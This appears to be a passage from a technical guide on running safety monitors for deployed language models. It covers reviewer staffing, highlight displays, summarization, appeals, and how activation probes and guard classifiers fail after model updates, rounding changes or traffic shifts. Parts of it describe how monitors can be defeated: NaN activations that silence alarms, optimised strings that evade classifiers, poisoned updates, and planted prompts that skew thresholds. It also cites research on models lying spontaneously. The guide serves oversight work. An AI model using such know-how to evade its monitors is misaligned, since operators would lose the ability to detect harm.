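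These highlights marked apparent support for an answer, whereas an alarm marks suspicious text. A safety reviewer might therefore make the opposite error and confirm a false alarm because the highlighted words look bad. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong explanations seemed able to change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

Suspicion highlights can still make reviewers miss errors in the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a probe for uncertain spans, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The danger is greatest when the model confidently repeats a false claim, because a monitor that looks for uncertainty won't highlight it. In the ankle answer, a reviewer who sees one highlighted citation should still check the other two.

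In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that written explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. If a guard model explains why it flagged an output, reviewers may therefore agree more often with its false alarms as well as its correct flags.

A better display can also leave people more confident than they should be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. The final display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Its effects are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly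 changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These effect sizes are rough because the studies were so small.

An operator should measure its reviewers' accuracy separately on harmful and harmless cases before adopting a display. Trust ratings aren't enough, because they don't show whether reviewers find more errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six designs for showing how factual a response was raised people's trust in the model.

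### The peak of a score and its cause

A highlight shows where the score was high, but the text that caused the alarm may be elsewhere. In the ankle answer, the invented citation starts at token 241, but the score doesn't pass the threshold until token 262. Training can also narrow the highlight. The span loss of Obeso and colleagues requires only one high score per false span, so a wholly invented citation may have only one highlighted token. Smoothing tends to move the peak later.

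The cause of an alarm can also lie much earlier, even in the prompt. For example, "Click here" may score high only because the user asked several messages earlier how to imitate a bank. A reviewer who sees just the highlighted sentence would miss that context.

An operator can test a highlight by replacing the highlighted words with neutral ones and running the monitor again. If the monitor is a probe, this means running the monitored model over the edited text. If the score falls from 0.93 to 0.30, the alarm depended on those words. If it stays at 0.90, something else was enough to cause the alarm. The operator can also replace other spans of the same length and compare the changes in score. These extra runs are practical because only flagged exchanges need them, but they explain only the score, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the text breaks the policy.

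Written reasons are harder to trust as explanations of why a monitor flagged an output. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, a guard model cited the right clause but largely ignored its content. Such a model could give a reviewer a relevant reason that had little to do with its decision. A named rule is a more trustworthy explanation because the system raises the alarm exactly when the rule's condition holds. However, each element in the rule comes from a trained detector that can be wrong.

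### Staffing for 1,090 alarms a day

The earlier service with a million exchanges a day produced 1,090 alarms, of which 90 were correct. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes

1,090 × 3 / 60 = 54.5 hours a day.

If a reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the service needs ten reviewers on duty every day. That requires a staff of about 13 working five-day weeks, not counting the extra staff needed for holidays and second opinions. Reviewers spend 36 minutes for each harmful exchange they find, nearly all of it on false alarms.

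Grouping alarms into cases saves review time when several come from the same user. Suppose the 90 correct alarms come from 15 users and the 1,000 false ones from 800 others. The first alarm in a case takes three minutes to review, and each further one takes 30 seconds because the reviewer already knows the context. The table compares grouping with other changes.

| Arrangement | Cases | Hours a day |
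|---|---|---|
| One alarm at a time | 1,090 | 54.5 |
| Highlights save 1.34 seconds per alarm | 1,090 | 54.1 |
| Highlights save 7.4% of the time | 1,090 | 50.5 |
| Highlights save 24% of the time | 1,090 | 41.3 |
| Alarms grouped into 950 conversations | 950 | 48.7 |
| Alarms grouped by user | 815 | 43.0 |
| Half as many false alarms | 590 | 29.5 |

The Snapchat result could mean that highlights save 24 minutes or four hours a day, depending on whether they save a fixed amount of time per review or a fixed share of it. Nobody has measured which applies to long exchanges. The 24% figure comes from the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who also missed more wrong answers. Halving the false alarms saves far more time than any of these displays, so an operator short of reviewers should first improve the monitor or add a second one.

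Grouping by user lowers precision from 8% of alarms to 2% of cases (15 of 815), but it makes harmful users easier to find. In this example, harmful users average six alarms each and harmless users average 1.25. If each harmful user has exactly six alarms and only 30 harmless users have as many as five, a reviewer who starts with users with at least five alarms will find all 15 harmful users in the first 45 cases, in about four hours. An attacker who needs only one exchange would end up at the back of this queue, so alarms about weapons or threats to life should bypass it.

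Long queues can also make reviewers less accurate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people come to trust automated outputs too much, and how repeated approval requests make their review reflexive, possibly long before any visible failure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to people can therefore be less safe than sending fewer. Suppose tired reviewers recognise 70% of the 90 harmful exchanges among 1,090 alarms, or 63. If a stricter threshold produces 400 alarms with 80 harmful exchanges, and rested reviewers recognise 90% of those exchanges, they find 72. These percentages are made up, but an operator can measure its own by mixing known harmful exchanges into the queue.

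Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review.

### Summaries of a user's activity

Anthropic groups and summarizes activity before people read it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for monitoring Claude's computer use. A language model summarizes each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines the summaries, usually from one user's exchanges, into a report that describes possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges.

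Reviewing many exchanges together can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single one. For example, a request to click a button may be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks, and a reviewer can tell which only by seeing many requests. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them.

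The reviewer reads the report first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a check on the citations, since the model that wrote the report also selected them and might have included only those that fit its conclusion. However, this procedure doesn't catch reports that wrongly make harmful activity look innocent, because the reviewer doesn't read the exchanges unless the report suggests a violation.

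Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the original text and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for decisions about harm. At those rates, about 44 of 1,090 summaries a day would be too inaccurate and 22 too incomplete. Reports on a user's whole activity were harder to grade, though Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice. The researchers don't publish how much time the summaries save.

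### Privacy and appeals

On the example service, reviewers read about 1,000 harmless exchanges a day, and some of these will contain diagnoses, family conflicts or trade secrets. Seeing more context helps reviewers make better decisions but intrudes further on users' privacy. An operator can reduce the intrusion by having reviewers open the flagged exchange first, then the conversation, and the account's history only if the case is still unclear, and by logging each step.

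Companies publish some of their access rules. Microsoft lets authorised employees read flagged text only on secure workstations and after a team manager approves the request. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original text, which makes sense because a summary can reveal the same private information, such as a diagnosis.

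Sumers and colleagues also give privacy as a reason not to have people read unflagged traffic, but some of that traffic needs to be sampled to find harm the monitor missed. A reasonable compromise is to run a second monitor on the sample and have people read only what it flags.

People also read conversations for purposes other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people read ChatGPT prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Retraining a monitor on reviewed cases also puts the text to a new use, so the operator should decide beforehand who may see it and how long to keep it, and should remove names and other details that the label doesn't depend on.

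Users can challenge some decisions. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company may tell users why it acted, considers any further information they send, and reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. The phishing tester, for example, could send proof of employment. The notice to the user should identify the exchange and the policy it broke. Including the highlighted tokens and their scores would help an attacker find wording that avoids detection.

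Successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese-language article about Anthropic's transparency report, lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. About 11% of the appeals succeeded, reversing about 0.4% of the bans. The share of wrong bans could be much higher than 0.4%, because most banned users never appealed and some rejected appeals may have been justified. It could also be well below 11%, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

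The 398,000 appeals also need staff. They come to about 2,200 a day, which would take 366 hours a day at ten minutes each. Each appeal should go to a reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict. That reviewer should read the exchange before opening the monitor's explanation, because a highlight that misled the first reviewer may also mislead the second.

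## Rechecking a monitor when the model or its use changes

A monitor that worked at launch can later fail while still producing scores and showing no error, so the operator has to test for failures. After a model update, a probe may read activations unlike those it was trained on. New serving software may round numbers differently, and new users may raise topics that the training data didn't cover.

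### Model updates and stale probes

Operators often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory. They also fine-tune models, often with adapters. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how both kinds of update affect linear probes that are left unchanged. Duan trained probes for four subjects at six depths in two small open models, then applied up to 12 updates to each model, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

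| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same adapters merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter trained on a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Losses also depended on what the probe detected. Of the probes for personal information, 57% lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling dangerous requests from safe ones that sound alike. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may explain part of the 57%. But fine-tuning on refusals did little damage to the probes for dangerous requests, so the topic of an update does not reliably predict which probes it will damage.

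AUROC understates how much detection worsens at strict thresholds. The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but their detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a small extra test, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes that read responses and by 0.03 for probes that read prompts.

Updating a model usually preserves the information a probe needs. Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the old probes had lost. The direction representing a concept such as "harmful" had apparently moved, so the old probes' weights no longer aligned with it.

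That makes a repair possible without labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix **A** that turns each new activation vector **h** into something close to the old one. The operator then applies the old probe to **A**·**h** instead of **h**. In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan's threshold was low, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or scored above 0.70, but the results were much better than that. The probes for personal information returned to their original score of about 0.86.

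### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

A probe can pass Duan's AUROC criteria and still be unusable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, and all 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria.

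For example, suppose a monitor's scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, on harmful and harmless prompts alike, the ranking and AUROC stay the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so it flags 15% of harmless prompts.

Duan's repair doesn't fix this. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 of 27 with the other. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the nine tests of their first phase. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

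### Text monitors and new writing styles

An update to the monitored model can't change the score a text monitor gives a particular text, because the monitor has its own weights. For a monitor that reads the model's activations, replacing the model is the most extreme change. In a pilot test in *CHORD* (2026), three kinds of hallucination detector did little better than guessing when they read another model's activations, even though all the models' activation vectors had the same length.

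Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a partial way round this. They describe an activation vector **h** by its angles to the vectors **a**_i of a few hundred fixed example texts:

*r*_i = arccos(**h** · **a**_i / (‖**h**‖ ‖**a**_i‖)).

To apply a probe trained on the old model's angles to a new model's angles, an operator only has to run the same examples through the new model. On one safety dataset, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for probes trained on the new model itself. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 0.73 and 0.89. An operator might use a transferred probe for a few days after changing models, but should test it on labelled examples first.

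A new model's writing style can still affect the accuracy of a text monitor. For instance, a guard model may flag medical answers that open with a warning about lethal doses if such warnings were rare in its training data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested older guard models on ten models' responses to attacks. The F1 of Llama Guard 3 ranged from 60 to 91 depending on which model had written the responses. Some of that spread may reflect how often each model gave harmful answers, since F1 depends on the share of positives. But the spread also differed between guard models. WildGuard, whose training responses came from several models, ranged from 80 to 95, while a guard model trained on one model's responses ranged from 31 to 89.

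A detector's performance can drop only slightly on text from models left out of its training. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector's average AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.808 on such text.

### Training data from other models

Builders often train a probe on off-policy data, meaning text that the monitored model didn't write. The probe learns from the activations the model produces while reading that text, but in use it reads the activations the model produces while writing its own. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) warns that the two sets of activations may differ for deception, because choosing to lie isn't the same as reproducing somebody else's lie.

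The evidence is mixed for invented facts. The Mistral probe of Obeso and colleagues worked about as well with another model's text as with Mistral's own, but *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe was worse at detecting a model's hallucinations when its training data was not specific to that model.

A monitor's accuracy can also depend on how builders got the model to misbehave when collecting training examples. Lies are easy to collect and label when the model is told to lie. In Luikham (2026), *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Llama-3.1-70B also lied without instructions, in situations that gave it a reason to. On these spontaneous lies, the best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on spontaneous ones. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed lies was almost perfect. When probes also had to identify the kind of lie,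 those trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for those trained on spontaneous lies. These results come from one model, and another model labelled the spontaneous lies.

The range of conversations in the training data may matter more than which model wrote them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, had four models write examples for three monitoring tasks. The writing model, the monitored model and the detail of the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed, while the task and the kind of conversation explained over 40%.

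Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on the others. AUROC was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.75 for detecting harmful replies and 0.59 for judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction. A probe typically needed only 7 to 17 examples of a particular kind of conversation to achieve half of its possible improvement on that kind. When a service adds a new use, such as summarising contracts, its operator should label a few dozen examples of that use before adding hundreds more of the old ones.

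### Rounding and missing scores

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together, so the same prompt may produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

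In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models and compared their verdicts between runs with different batch sizes and number formats. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the prompt, compared with 2.8% when they read the 20th generated token.

Nearly all of that increase came from changes in the text. Sometimes two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, and a rounding difference decides between them, so the two runs continue with different words. With the common bfloat16 format, changing only the batch size made the text diverge by token 20 in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it hadn't.

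Most of these verdict changes did not show up in overall accuracy, which moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points at token 20, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case. The tests used two easy tasks, spam and film reviews, and batches of at most 16. Verdicts would probably change more often for safety probes with strict thresholds and harder cases.

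A number format can also break a probe completely. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number that 16-bit floating point can hold, and most of the stored values became "not a number". In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a probe that reads it would never raise an alarm.

Text monitors can also return nothing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) limited three older reasoning models to 16 tokens per verdict. None gave a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because hidden reasoning used up the limit. If software replaces an empty reply with a default score, the monitor appears to work. One of the models, o3, needed about 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts and 117 to score half of the attacks, so a limit tested only on harmless prompts could be too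 low for attacks. Operators should count missing scores and treat each one as a fault.

### New users and topics

Users can change even if the model and its software stay the same. An operator can look for this without labels by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong did so for four text classifiers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

*D* = max_s |*F*_recent(*s*) − *F*_reference(*s*)|,

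where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 60% of the last 100 are, *D* is at least 0.35. An alarm follows when *D* passes a threshold set on unchanged traffic.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 streams. With a window of 100 scores, it needed about 40 new prompts on average to do so. In 106 streams, however, it raised an alarm before the change or on the matching unchanged traffic. The test was fairly easy, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the switch to them was abrupt.

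Leong tested the detector on 22 prompts that one classifier had scored as safe because of an optimised string of characters. Most of their scores looked like those of ordinary traffic, and the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier is more useful against such attacks. In a larger test, Llama Guard 3 gave a very different result from the first classifier on 37 of 49 such prompts.

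The detector also missed small changes. In a simulation, it caught 80% of changes only once the new prompts made up 20% of traffic. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, harmful traffic could grow a hundredfold and still be only 1% of the total. A cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over many scores, detected a change after about 930 prompts when new prompts made up 4% of traffic. But on varied harmless traffic, one run of this method raised constant false alarms while another raised few, and Leong didn't resolve the conflict.

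The main detector also performed worse on varied traffic, with its false-alarm rate rising from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting its threshold on that mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed. If a school starts using the service for chemistry homework, scores may rise while the monitor stays as accurate as before. Accuracy can also fall on a task that looks familiar. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), hallucination probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from a new dataset but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although their training data had included summaries. An operator needs labels to tell whether accuracy has changed.

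### A schedule of checks

| When | Check | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update to the model, the monitor or the serving software | Replay a fixed test set | Many changed verdicts, missing scores, or lower detection of any kind of harm |
| After the replay, and whenever traffic changes | Set the threshold again on fresh harmless units | A false-positive rate over budget, or far below it |
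| Every week | Label a random sample of traffic that raised no alarm | More missed harm, or a new kind of conversation |
| During a probe's retraining | Run a text monitor on all traffic | Harm that the old probe would have missed |

The test set should contain complete exchanges, and the operator should feed the stored text to the updated model. If the model writes new responses instead, differences in the text will hide the effect of the update on the probe. Running a text monitor on new responses to the same prompts separately tests whether it can handle the new style.

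An update can change many verdicts even when the total number of alarms barely changes. Suppose the old version flags 20 of 2,000 stored harmless prompts and the new one flags 22. Thirteen of the old alarms may have disappeared and 15 new ones appeared, for 28 changed verdicts. At Khatri's rate for prompts, rounding would change only one or two verdicts in 2,000, so the update probably caused most of the 28.

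The set also needs labelled harmful examples of every kind the monitor should catch. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and weakens detection of a single category. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. Labelled examples from each category revealed it, but AUROC and an estimate of the false-positive rate did not. If harmful examples still rank well above harmless ones after an ordinary update, a new threshold may be enough. Otherwise the operator should realign or retrain the probe before setting a new threshold.

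The harmless units used to set the new threshold should come from current traffic, and there should be enough of them for the chosen false-positive rate, at least 299 for a 1% rate with 95% confidence. Someone should check them for harmful examples. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted harmful prompts can push it above nearly all the other scores. When Shire and Kim did this, the monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

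Random samples of unflagged traffic can take weeks to show that a monitor is missing more harm. If one unflagged exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a weekly sample of 10,000 contains one harmful exchange on average. If the rate triples, the average rises to three, but 8% of weeks at the original rate would also contain three or more by chance. Over four weeks, the expected counts are 4 and 12, and the original rate would produce 12 or more less than once in 1,000 such periods. The weekly labels are still useful because they can reveal a new kind of conversation long before the count of missed harm becomes reliable.

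A text monitor can take over while the operator retrains a probe. If it normally serves as the second stage of a cascade, it needs enough computing capacity to read all the traffic. It also needs a separate threshold for unfiltered traffic, because the probe no longer screens out harmless exchanges that the text monitor would wrongly flag. The text monitor's alarms can help the operator find training examples for the new probe, but people should label those examples, or the probe will learn the text monitor's mistakes.
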